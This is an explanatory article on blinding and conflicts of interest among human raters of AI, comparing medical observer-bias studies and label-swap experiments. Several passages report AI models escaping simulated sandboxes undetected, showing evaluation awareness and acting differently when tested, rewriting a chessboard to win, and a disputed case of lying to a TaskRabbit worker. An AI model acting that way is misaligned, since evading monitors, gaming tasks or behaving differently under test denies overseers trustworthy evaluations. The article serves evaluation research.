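# Rater blinding and conflicts of interest in human evaluation of AI behaviour

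## What do human raters of AI behaviour do, and what can bias them?

Human raters read what an AI system wrote, or a log of what it did, and record a judgement called a label, such as "harmful", "acceptable", "answer A is better" or seven out of ten. Developers use labels to train models and to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and outside testers use them to check the developers. People's judgements tend to shift towards what they expect or want to see. This is called observer bias, and medical researchers have measured it by comparing assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received with assessors who did not.

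Raters of AI do four main jobs. In safety tests, a model is given a request, such as for help in tracking a former partner, and raters read the transcript and mark whether the reply broke the rules. For training, they pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the records of these choices are called preference data. In red-teaming, people try to make a model behave badly to find its weaknesses, and raters decide whether each attack worked. This can be hard to judge, because a model may refuse in its first line and then supply half of what the attacker wanted. Lastly, experts and the developer's own staff give opinions on what a model can do.

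All four jobs appear in the *System Card* (2026) that the AI developer Anthropic published in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Workers hired through data platforms do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Panels of biologists and chemists score how much the model could help someone build a weapon.

AI models now do much of the grading, but human labels are still the standard for checking their accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, built an automated monitor to spot cheating in its evaluations. To estimate how much the monitor missed, AISI checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. If those people overlooked some kind of cheating, the estimate doesn't account for it.

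### From a label to a decision

Suppose a rater prefers answer A, which is warm and slightly wrong, to answer B, which is curt and correct. Engineers combine this choice with many thousands of others to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. The training pushes the reward model to score A above B. Engineers then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. By then nobody is likely to look at the original choice again, and if enough raters preferred warmth to accuracy, the finished model's answers will also favour warmth over accuracy.

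Evaluations that inform release decisions involve fewer people. For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each team had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease, and independent experts then graded the plans. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease experts on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

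Under Anthropic's process, subject experts write up such findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The threshold was whether the model could replace the scarce specialists a team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic called the crop exercise the strongest sign from any single evaluation that it could, but also considered the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, though much less clearly than its predecessors, and released the general-access version with filters on frontier biology. The graders ranked only six plans, so a little leniency towards one could have changed the order, and it therefore matters a lot whether they knew which plans came from specialists.

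Thresholds of this kind also leave room for judgement by the people who make the final decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, repeats the conclusion on novel weapons "with some uncertainty". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described the procedure for the version after that: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks this mostly produces good decisions, and agreed with this one, but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. If nobody sets that score in advance, a decision-maker's expectations can settle a borderline case.

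### Bias, random error and disagreement

Raters can make random errors or biased ones. Random errors, such as misreading a negation or clicking the wrong button when tired, affect the old and new models alike. They make the difference between the models harder to detect, and collecting more labels helps. Bias consistently favours one model. For example, a rater who expects the new model to be safer may give it the benefit of the doubt in every borderline case. Another ten thousand labels from the same rater will repeat the bias while making the result look more certain.

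Raters can also disagree because they hold different standards. For example, a nurse and a lawyer may both read a transcript correctly but differ on whether an AI system should state the maximum dose of a painkiller without asking why the user wants to know. A study that counts the minority view as a mistake loses information about what people think is acceptable. However, slips, biases and differences in standards can all produce the same conflicting labels, so the labels alone may not show why two raters disagreed.

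### What blinding hides, and what it leaves

Blinding means keeping from a person information that could sway their judgement. For a rater who compares an old model with a new one, the organiser can hide several things:

- the source model, so that a famous name does not colour the reading;
- the condition, meaning which of the versions under comparison wrote the answer (a rater may know that every answer came from one company and still not know which came after the new safety training);
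- the hypothesis, for instance that the new version ought to refuse more often;
- the labels that other raters gave, so that a second opinion really is one;
- what depends on the result, such as a launch date or a bonus.

A rater may learn any one of these while the rest stay hidden. A rater who does not know which model wrote a reply, but can see that three colleagues marked it "harmful", is blind only to the model's identity. A statement that raters were blind is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was hidden from them.

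Lack of blinding is one of three problems that often occur together but need separate treatment. An unblinded rater has information that could sway the label. An interested rater has a conflict of interest because they stand to gain or lose from the result. A self-involved rater helped produce what they are rating.

Each of these problems can occur alone. A contractor who earns a flat hourly wage, has no tie to any AI company, and grades replies under a header naming the model is unblinded but has neither of the other problems. A developer's employee who owns shares in the company might grade transcripts from tests that other people ran, with every model name removed. This rater cannot favour the employer's model specifically but can still grade every model leniently, and a shareholder has reason to want a low count of violations. A red-teamer on a fixed fee might attack a model known only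 by a code number and then decide whether the attack succeeded. This rater has no financial stake in the answer and doesn't know whose model it is, but remembers what the attack was for and reads the reply in that light. Removing model names helps with the contractor but not with the red-teamer, whose bias comes from having taken part in the conversation.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and the most significant factor was its staff's experience of working with the model. Those staff knew which model they were using, worked for the company that wanted to release it, and were judging sessions in which they had taken part. It is hard to say which way this would bias their judgement. A wish to release the model and a researcher's pride in being hard to replace both favour the answer "not close", while enthusiasm for a new tool favours the opposite.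 Anthropic also cited other evidence, including consistent findings from the outside evaluator METR and a sample of 886 everyday uses, in 41 of which the model stated an unverified guess as fact.

Some participants in the biological tests also rated their own work. The same card describes the catastrophic scenarios that expert red-teamers developed with the model as "self-graded to be largely feasible", whereas external experts independently graded the outputs of a separate trial. Mowshowitz quotes results from a later exercise with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, though none had tried the task without it.

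### Subjects, raters and analysts

A drug trial can blind the patients, the people who assess them, and the statisticians. AI evaluation has counterparts for each group, and most of this section concerns the raters. Analysts also matter because they decide what to count. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, reports that in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes AISI built to contain a model, 45% of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out escaped without triggering an alarm. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total. Counting every run gives about 16%. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. An analyst who chooses between them before learning which model is which cannot pick the one that favours a preferred model.

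Subjects are harder to blind than raters. In Anthropic's trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet, and the organisers could not have hidden from them which group they were in. The model under test is also a subject, and it often shows signs of suspecting a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell testing from real use and adapt its behaviour, for example by acting more safely during a test.

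AISI's December 2026 post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined a stricter measure from Anthropic's own tests of the same model, which looked at whether the model acted on the possibility of a test rather than only considering it. An investigator using tools that read the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge scored it from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score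 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the card gives little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

Blinding the raters does nothing about this. They may label every transcript correctly and still describe behaviour that occurs mainly in tests.

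### A precedent from ape-language research

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner took in an infant chimpanzee named Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs over the first few years, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought a breakthrough was near.

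The people who interpreted the apes' signs had also raised the apes. The Gardners brought Washoe up like a child, and Patterson called herself Koko's "mother". These observers were not blinded, and they had a stake in the outcome because a positive result promised lasting fame. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount that researchers wrote down the feats that impressed them most and never worked out how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

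Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for a positive result as much as anyone, and had imagined taking the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky to Africa as an interpreter. But he documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs, and the videotapes showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they expected. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century for doing arithmetic, had relied on the same sort of unwitting cue. One of Nim's best-known "sentences" ran to 16 signs and amounted to asking for an orange over and over. Terrace's complete record left him much less room than other researchers had to pick out favourable examples.

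Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, argue that these faults recur in research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They observe that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about powerful AI, and so may expect scheming and read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They think the risk is greater because a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers. Their main example of reliance on anecdote is a much-repeated story in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, supposedly set out to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, and a researcher did the browsing because the model could not.

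Summerfield and colleagues also discuss how behaviour was labelled in a study of models playing chess against a strong engine. The study counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the model might have been trying to confuse the engine, but it might simply have played badly. Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but DeepSeek R1 tried this in 8%.

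All this gives good reason to suspect observer bias in the scheming literature, but the paper does not measure it, because there was no blind re-rating of the transcripts. The paper also addresses an objection many safety researchers would raise, that if scheming could be catastrophic, evaluators should accept weak evidence of it and act early. It argues that people should assess the evidence without bias and use the stakes to decide how to respond, because judging evidence by how much its conclusion matters invites groupthink.

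Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers, welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. Hubinger agreed that any claim about how likely a model is to misbehave needs controls and counts, since a researcher can instruct a model to do almost anything. For a claim about capability, a single demonstration can be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident, though that is easy to misjudge. Hubinger thought controls matter least in red-teaming, which tries to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its specification, and needs only one counterexample to do so. Hubinger also defended describing models in terms of beliefs and desires, and suggested that the early ape research may have been closer to the truth than its critics admit.

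The logic of the counterexample is sound, but a rater still has to label the output a violation, and the rater's expectations can bias that label. The risk is greater for an odd chess move, which takes a lot of interpretation, than for a rewritten chessboard, which takes little.

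## How much does unblinded assessment distort results in medicine?

In dozens of clinical trials, a blinded assessor and an unblinded one have judged the same patients, a comparison that the scheming studies lack. On average, the unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more favourably. Comparisons between separate trials give less consistent results, and researchers still dispute the size of the effect.

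### Judging the same patients twice

A simple way to look for the bias is to compare trials of the same treatment with and without blinded assessors, and see which report larger benefits. But these trials also differ in other ways that could affect their results, a problem statisticians call confounding. A team careful enough to blind its assessors may also lose track of fewer patients, or may treat sicker patients, and either difference could also explain less favourable results.

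In a paired design, a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same outcome in the same patients, so the mix of patients, dose and quality of care cannot explain a difference between their verdicts. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of how trial methods affect results. Three compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome within each trial. A fourth used trials that had randomly assigned some patients to a blinded part and others to an unblinded part. The other 20 compared different trials within meta-analyses, which pool trials on the same question, so other differences between the trials could have affected the comparisons.

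Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, searched for trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a fracture had healed. They excluded trials in which the two assessors could see each other's results, or in which the blinded assessor had clearly found out the treatment, for example because ceramic material showed up on an X-ray. They obtained usable data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients. Fifteen of the trials tested surgery or another procedure. Only six of the 21 had published both sets of results in full, and the rest of the data came from the researchers who ran the trials or from the US drug regulator.

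One of these trials tested honey dressings on 368 people with leg ulcers. Nurses who knew which dressing each patient wore inspected the ulcers in person, and a blinded reviewer judged photographs of them. In two trials of laser surgery for angina, a cardiologist who knew the treatment interviewed the patients and graded their chest pain. For the blinded assessment, an assistant interviewed the patients and a cardiologist graded their pain from the interview.

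### The ratio of odds ratios

Hróbjartsson's team compared the two assessors using the ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a new dressing and another 100 the usual dressing, then counts the wounds still unhealed after 12 weeks.

| Assessor | Unhealed, new dressing | Unhealed, usual dressing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Unblinded, lenient to the new dressing | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.43 |
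| Unblinded, lenient to both | 30 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.67 |

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes. The blinded assessor's results give odds of 40/60 with the new dressing and 50/50 with the usual one. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.67, and a ratio below 1 favours the new dressing. The assessor in the second row counts as successes ten patients with the new dressing whom the blinded assessor counted as failures, which lowers the odds ratio to 0.43.

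The ratio of odds ratios is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, here 0.43 / 0.67 = 0.64. A ratio of 1 means that the two assessors found the same effect, and a ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessor found a larger benefit. Researchers often describe 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration, but that percentage refers to the odds ratio and can make the distortion sound smaller than it is. In this example the apparent benefit doubles, from 10 fewer failures per hundred patients to 20.

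The assessor in the third row is just as lenient toward the new dressing but applies the same leniency to the usual one. The odds ratio returns to 0.67 and the ratio of odds ratios to 1, even though this assessor misjudged 21 patients instead of 10.

### What the unblinded assessors missed

Across the 21 trials, the pooled ratio of odds ratios was also 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.43 to 0.96. Unblinded assessors gave the more favourable estimate in 15 trials, and the ratios in individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. In the 12 trials where Hróbjartsson and colleagues could match the blinded and unblinded assessments of each patient, the pooled ratio was closer to 1 and more precise, at 0.76 (0.61 to 0.94).

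The unblinded assessors were too generous to all patients, but more so to those who had received the new treatment. They recorded 421 failures in the treated groups, 35% fewer than the blinded assessors' 649, and 563 in the control groups, 18% fewer than the blinded assessors' 686.

In 16 of the 21 trials, the two assessors also used different procedures, such as a live inspection and a photograph, which may have contributed to their disagreement. A photograph might make a nearly healed wound look unhealed, but that should raise the count of failures in both groups. It wouldn't explain why the gap between the assessors was about twice as wide among treated patients. In the five trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the ratio was 0.72, not far from the 0.61 in the others. This check is weak, though, because with so few trials the interval ran from 0.27 to 1.92.

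A little disagreement between assessors was enough to produce the bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients, with no correction for agreement by chance. They disagreed about a median of 28% of patients in the treated groups and 16% in the control groups. Many of these disagreements cancel out, because an assessor may be stricter than the other about one patient and more lenient about the next, so only the surplus in one direction shifts the result. Changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial, or two or three people, would have brought the ratio back to 1.

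Researchers often cite a multiple sclerosis trial in which unblinded neurologists found a significant benefit from plasma exchange, a procedure that replaces the liquid part of the blood, but blinded neurologists did not. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn that this result may be atypical, because it varied between time points and appeared for only one of the two experimental treatments. In their analysis of the trial, the ratio was 0.81, and changing the verdict on two of the 140 patients would have removed the difference.

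Two reviewers scored each unblinded assessor's overall involvement in the trial from 1 to 5, as a rough sign of how much that person wanted the treatment to work. These scores did not significantly predict the bias (P = 0.60, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong 60% of the time). The reviewers worked from copies of the trial reports with the comparison between blinded and unblinded results blanked out, so that it could not influence their scores.

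This is weak evidence that involvement is harmless, because there were only 21 trials and it may be hard to tell from a published report what result an assessor hoped for. There is a stronger theoretical reason to expect subjectivity to matter, but its association with bias was not statistically significant either (P = 0.27), although the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. Trials with industry funding also showed more bias than the rest (0.51 against 0.88), but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. These trials therefore do not establish that bias grows with the assessor's stake.

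Assessors' expectations do not always favour the new treatment. In a trial comparing oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for an eye infection, the unblinded assessments leaned strongly towards the intravenous version, presumably because doctors had more faith in it. Because predispositions vary between trials, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 0.64 as a correction factor. Some of their 21 trials probably had neutral assessors, who would pull the average towards 1, so a trial whose assessors badly want a particular result could be far more biased than the average.

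### Scales and waiting times

The same group reviewed paired trials with two other kinds of outcome. In its 2013 result for measurement scales, such as symptom severity scores, unblinded assessors saw more benefit than blinded ones by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40), according to Page and colleagues. The standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores are spread. By a common convention, a treatment that shifts scores by 0.2 standard deviations has a small effect, so a bias of this size could make a useless treatment look slightly useful.

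The third review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014), covers outcomes measured as the time until an event, such as the progression of an eye infection. The usual measure is the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the event occurs in the two groups. In seven trials of a new treatment against a standard comparison, the unblinded hazard ratio was 0.73 times the blinded one (0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%.

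The 0.73 figure leaves out four trials of the eye infection, all of which compared oral and intravenous forms of one drug. In those trials the bias favoured the intravenous form (1.33, interval 0.98 to 1.82). All 11 trials together give 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which is compatible with no bias. Separating the four trials is reasonable, because averaging biases in opposite directions hides both. But 0.73 then describes only trials in which the assessors had the usual reasons to favour the new treatment, and someone has to judge which trials those are.

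### Comparing separate trials

Hróbjartsson also helped to conceive the largest challenge to these findings, a project called MetaBLIND. Its 2020 paper, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues), covered 142 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, containing 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis included both blinded and unblinded trials. The researchers worked out who had been blinded in each trial, and wrote to the investigators of newer trials when the published report left this unclear.

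The 46 meta-analyses of outcomes that depended on an observer's judgement included 397 trials. The average ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. The ratio was 0.94 for outcomes of low subjectivity, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high, so the most subjective outcomes showed no sign of extra bias. This is the reverse of the expected order, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. Blinding the patients or the staff who treated them made no clear difference on average either.

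Page and colleagues found almost the same figure four years earlier. When they pooled four studies that compared blinded and unblinded trials, the ratio for outcome assessors was 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). Those studies mixed subjective and objective outcomes. Objective outcomes leave an assessor little room for bias, so including them would dilute the measured effect.

Confounding could hide a real bias in comparisons like these, but Moustgaard and colleagues expected it to exaggerate the bias. Trials with blinded assessors tend to be more rigorous. For example, their odds of properly concealing the allocation sequence, so that staff could not steer particular patients into particular groups, were three times as high as those of unblinded trials. Poor methods elsewhere should therefore make the results of unblinded trials look too favourable. Adjusting for such weaknesses one at a time hardly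 changed the result.

But some differences between trials could have the opposite effect. Pragmatic trials admit a broad range of patients and do little to make them stick to the treatment. They may be less likely to use blinding and may find smaller benefits. If so, the smaller benefits would offset the unblinded assessors' generosity, and the ratio would be near 1.

Errors in sorting the trials would also pull the ratio towards 1. MetaBLIND generally treated assessors as blind if the trial report mentioned a placebo and used the phrase "double blind", but some probably were not. Others may have guessed the treatment during the trial. The selection of trials could also matter, because MetaBLIND had to leave out any question on which every trial blinded its assessors, and the researchers running trials may have been most careful to blind assessors where they most expected bias.

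Imprecision may explain part of the conflict. The MetaBLIND interval reaches down to 0.86 and the 2012 review's reaches up to 0.96, so a true average of about 0.9 would fit both. But an average of 0.64 is well outside the MetaBLIND interval. Confounding or misclassification could explain the rest of the conflict, or the paired trials may have been unusual, since few trials use two sets of assessors and those that do mostly have highly subjective outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues wrote that their result surprised them, and recommended that trials keep using blinding until someone replicates the study.

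Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined both kinds of evidence in a review of 47 studies. For yes-or-no outcomes, three paired studies covering 83 trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), a smaller and more precisely estimated bias than in the 2012 review. Twelve studies that compared separate trials, without adjusting for other features of the trials, gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). The one adjusted estimate, which matches the MetaBLIND analysis, was 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). The reviewers had moderate certainty in the paired result, low certainty in the unadjusted comparison and very low in the adjusted one.

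Pitre and colleagues conclude that lack of blinding may modestly exaggerate benefits in some situations, and that readers should be cautious about unblinded trials. They compare these trials with studies that do not assign treatments at random. Such studies often agree with randomised trials, but nobody can reliably tell which ones will, so medical reviewers trust all of them less. They suggest that unblinded trials may warrant the same caution.

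Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) were more confident in a later review, *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They estimated the ratio for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes at 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) and rated the certainty as high. Some of the difference in confidence comes from the grading rules. Pitre's team lowered a result's certainty rating if its interval crossed 0.90, their threshold for a bias large enough to matter, and that rule would also lower the rating of the 0.69 estimate. Together, the two reviews make it likely that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits when the outcome is subjective. The average size of the exaggeration is still uncertain, and any ratio from about 0.65 to 0.9 is defensible.

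### Side effects

These results all concern the benefits of treatment. Safety evaluations of AI are more like studies of side effects, because the evaluator is looking for harm and may hope not to find any. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assembled 629 meta-analyses of harms from medicines, covering 10,069 trials. To limit confounding, it compared blinded and unblinded trials only if they had tested the same drug at the same daily dose against the same kind of control, which excluded most of the trials.

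Here the odds ratio counts harms, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the unblinded trials found less harm. The ratio was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88) when patients knew which treatment they were receiving, based on 82 trials, and 0.68 (0.53 to 0.87) when the staff treating them knew, based on 81. Lack of blinding was therefore associated with an underestimate of harm. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, since patients who know they are on a new drug might blame it for unrelated symptoms. MetaBLIND offers some support for the underestimate. In its 20 meta-analyses of harms, trials without double blinding gave a ratio of 0.64, though the interval of 0.38 to 1.04 just includes no difference.

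For outcome assessors, however, Xu and colleagues found no effect. The ratio was 1.00, with a narrow interval (0.94 to 1.07) because 858 trials contributed to it. They found no effect for subjective harms either. One explanation they offer is that patients and clinical staff report most harms themselves. Blinding a safety panel then cannot recover a case of diarrhoea that patients or staff decided not to mention. Some trials may also have blinded their assessors only for benefits.

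The study is observational and lost nearly a quarter of its trials to missing data, so it can't establish that unblinding caused the lower counts. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that the 2012 result for benefits applies equally to harms.

### From patients to AI outputs

Two of the conditions that produce observer bias in medicine also hold when people rate AI. First, the outcome takes judgement, since whether a reply gives real help with a crime is at least as debatable as whether a wound has healed. Second, the people involved often hope the new version will do better. A team that has spent months on safety training wants to see fewer violations afterwards. If its members behave like the unblinded clinicians, they will overlook some violations by both models, but more by the new one. Raters who expect to find scheming might make the opposite error, much as the doctors in the eye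 trials favoured the established treatment. The medical averages can't show how large either error would be, because none of these trials involved people rating text.

The harms study suggests asking at what stage a person's knowledge affects the results. A contractor who labels every transcript in a fixed set is like the outcome assessor. A red-teamer who chooses which conversations to report, or an employee who decides whether an odd incident is worth logging, is closer to the patient or the nurse. Blinding the contractor does not recover failures that the red-teamer or employee never reported.

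A doctor who knows which treatment a patient is receiving can affect the patient's health as well as the record of it, for instance by giving extra care. Patients who know which group they are in can also react to it. According to the review *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, those in control groups then drop out more often than treated patients. This problem mostly doesn't arise in AI evaluation, because a rater who reads a finished transcript cannot change what the model wrote. Red-teamers are the exception, because their expectations can steer the conversation as it happens.

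The other large difference is that a saved transcript preserves the whole exchange with an AI, while a wound that has since healed leaves at most a photograph. The same review warns that no analysis can reliably correct a trial's results once unblinded people have biased them. But if an AI developer learns that its raters knew which model was which, it can remove the names and have other people label the same text. It can also have blinded and unblinded raters read identical text and compare their ratings, which avoids a complication in the medical trials, where some assessors saw the patient and others saw a photograph.

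Hróbjartsson's team advises against checking only a subsample of patients blind, because the subsample is too small to detect a bias. When transcripts take a few minutes each to read, an evaluator can often re-rate the full set blind. Expert grading costs more, but Anthropic's crop disease exercise produced only six plans, and a second panel could grade those without knowing who wrote them.

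## Does knowing the source change how people rate AI output?

A source label is a statement, true or false, of who or what produced a text. In several recent experiments, people rated the same text differently when its label changed, in one case by nearly one point on a five-point scale. Other experiments found no effect. These studies resemble AI evaluation more closely than the medical trials do, because the participants read text. But most compare the labels "human" and "AI", whereas a rater in an AI evaluation is more likely to know which model or version wrote an answer.

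### Holding the text fixed

If readers rate a story they know an AI system wrote lower than a story by a novelist, they may think less of AI writing, or the story may be worse. A label-swap experiment separates these explanations by keeping the text the same and changing only the label. Some participants see the true source, some a false one, and some none. If the researchers assign participants to these groups at random, any difference in ratings too large to be chance must come from the label.

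In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tested whether knowing the source changes how people judge writing. They used *Exercises in Style* by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which retells one mundane incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each from a brief instruction. Each of 556 participants read five pairs of passages and in each pair chose the passage that better matched the intended style. One group saw the passages marked only "A" and "B", a second saw the correct author labels, and a third saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

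| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI judges that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points, or about one comparison in seven, between correct and swapped labels. The shift between correct labels and no labels was 7.5 points. This second comparison is more useful to an evaluator deciding whether to hide the source, because real evaluations seldom use false labels. Without labels, people preferred GPT-4's passages by a modest but statistically significant margin, but with correct labels they chose the two sources about equally often.

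One label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some participants may have been deferring to a famous author. Haverals and Martin checked this with two other pairs of labels, "a human" and "an award-winning AI", then the more neutral "Human-authored" and "AI-authored". The bias was about as large as before, but they ran these checks only on AI judges. Nobody knows how much of the 13.7-point shift among human participants would remain if the human author were anonymous.

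### Overlooking errors under a "human" label

The Queneau experiment cannot show whether people marked the "AI" passage down or the "human" one up, because every participant chose between two labelled passages. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, avoided this problem by giving each participant a single label for everything they read. Their 505 participants, all in the United States, used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Whatever the label, people had written all the comments with some help from AI.

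| Label on every comment | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The "human" label raised ratings of fallacious comments by 0.95 points, while the "AI" label made almost no difference. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. People therefore rated fallacious comments roughly 1.4 points below sound ones when there was no label, but only about half a point below under the "human" label. They were just as confident in their ratings. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less critically.

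If the same thing happens in safety testing, raters who trust the source of an answer will pass acceptable answers as often as before but miss more violations, so checking only their ratings of acceptable answers would not reveal the problem. This is an extrapolation from news comments, and most safety tests do not label any answer as "human". The closest parallel is a test that compares a model's work with human experts' work. Graders who know which is which may overlook the experts' mistakes and so underestimate the model.

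People also change their opinion of an author when they learn that the author used AI. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a thank-you letter, an encyclopedia entry and a passage from a novel, and to rate the supposed author. GPT-4o had generated all the texts. The researchers then told readers that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted the affected sentences, and asked for new ratings. Readers now generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and fell less among readers who knew more about AI.

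These ratings are judgements of the author, and a well-written letter of thanks can still seem insincere once the reader learns that a machine wrote it. A rater grading a chatbot's answer for accuracy has no such reason to be disappointed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people regard users of AI than of how they grade its output.

Even experts' ratings seem to be affected by whether they think AI was involved in writing a text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with expertise in machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one, to rate research abstracts. Each abstract came in three versions, one written by the paper's authors, one edited by a language model, and one written from scratch by the model. Half of the readers were told which version was which, and the other half had to guess. The guesses were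 unreliable, but readers' beliefs about AI involvement were still correlated with their ratings of clarity, credibility and other qualities.

Raters can therefore still guess the source when a label is removed, sometimes with good reason, since a model may have a recognisable style. The link between guesses and ratings is harder to interpret than the effect of a label swap, because nobody assigned the guesses at random. A reader who finds an abstract dull may conclude that a machine wrote it, in which case the low opinion led to the guess. These readers gave the AI-edited versions the best ratings and the wholly generated ones the worst, so they did not object to all AI involvement.

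### Flaws that are easy to check

The effect of the label varied widely among Queneau's 30 styles. In a few, it moved people's choices by more than 30 points toward the text labelled "human", and in some it moved them away from it. The clearest reversal was for the lipogram, a text that must avoid a given letter, in this case "e". The human translation contained none, while GPT-4's version contained nine. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labelled "human". The AI judges shifted the other way, from 11 of 38 choosing it under the correct label to 23 of 36 under the "human" label, and some of them praised it for avoiding the letter.

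Haverals and Martin take this to mean that people apply a rule they can verify, regardless of the label. That would explain why the usual effect was absent, but not why it reversed. With about 30 people in each group and 30 styles to choose from, a few reversals should occur by chance. Science fiction, which has no rule that a reader could check by counting letters, also showed a small reversal (from 19 of 31 to 18 of 33).

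The fallacy experiment also shows that a label can have a large effect on ratings even when there is a right answer, since a fallacy is an error in the argument and not a matter of taste. But fallacies are hard to spot, and Nahar and colleagues note that even expert annotators often disagreed about the ones in this dataset, whereas a forbidden letter is easy to find once a reader looks for it. Labels may matter most when the flaw is hard to see, which would reconcile the two results, though neither experiment was designed to test this. In a safety test, a rater can easily check whether a model refused, but is more likely to rely on the model's reputation when judging whether a chemical procedure it supplied would work, because that is much harder to assess.

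### Names of models and companies

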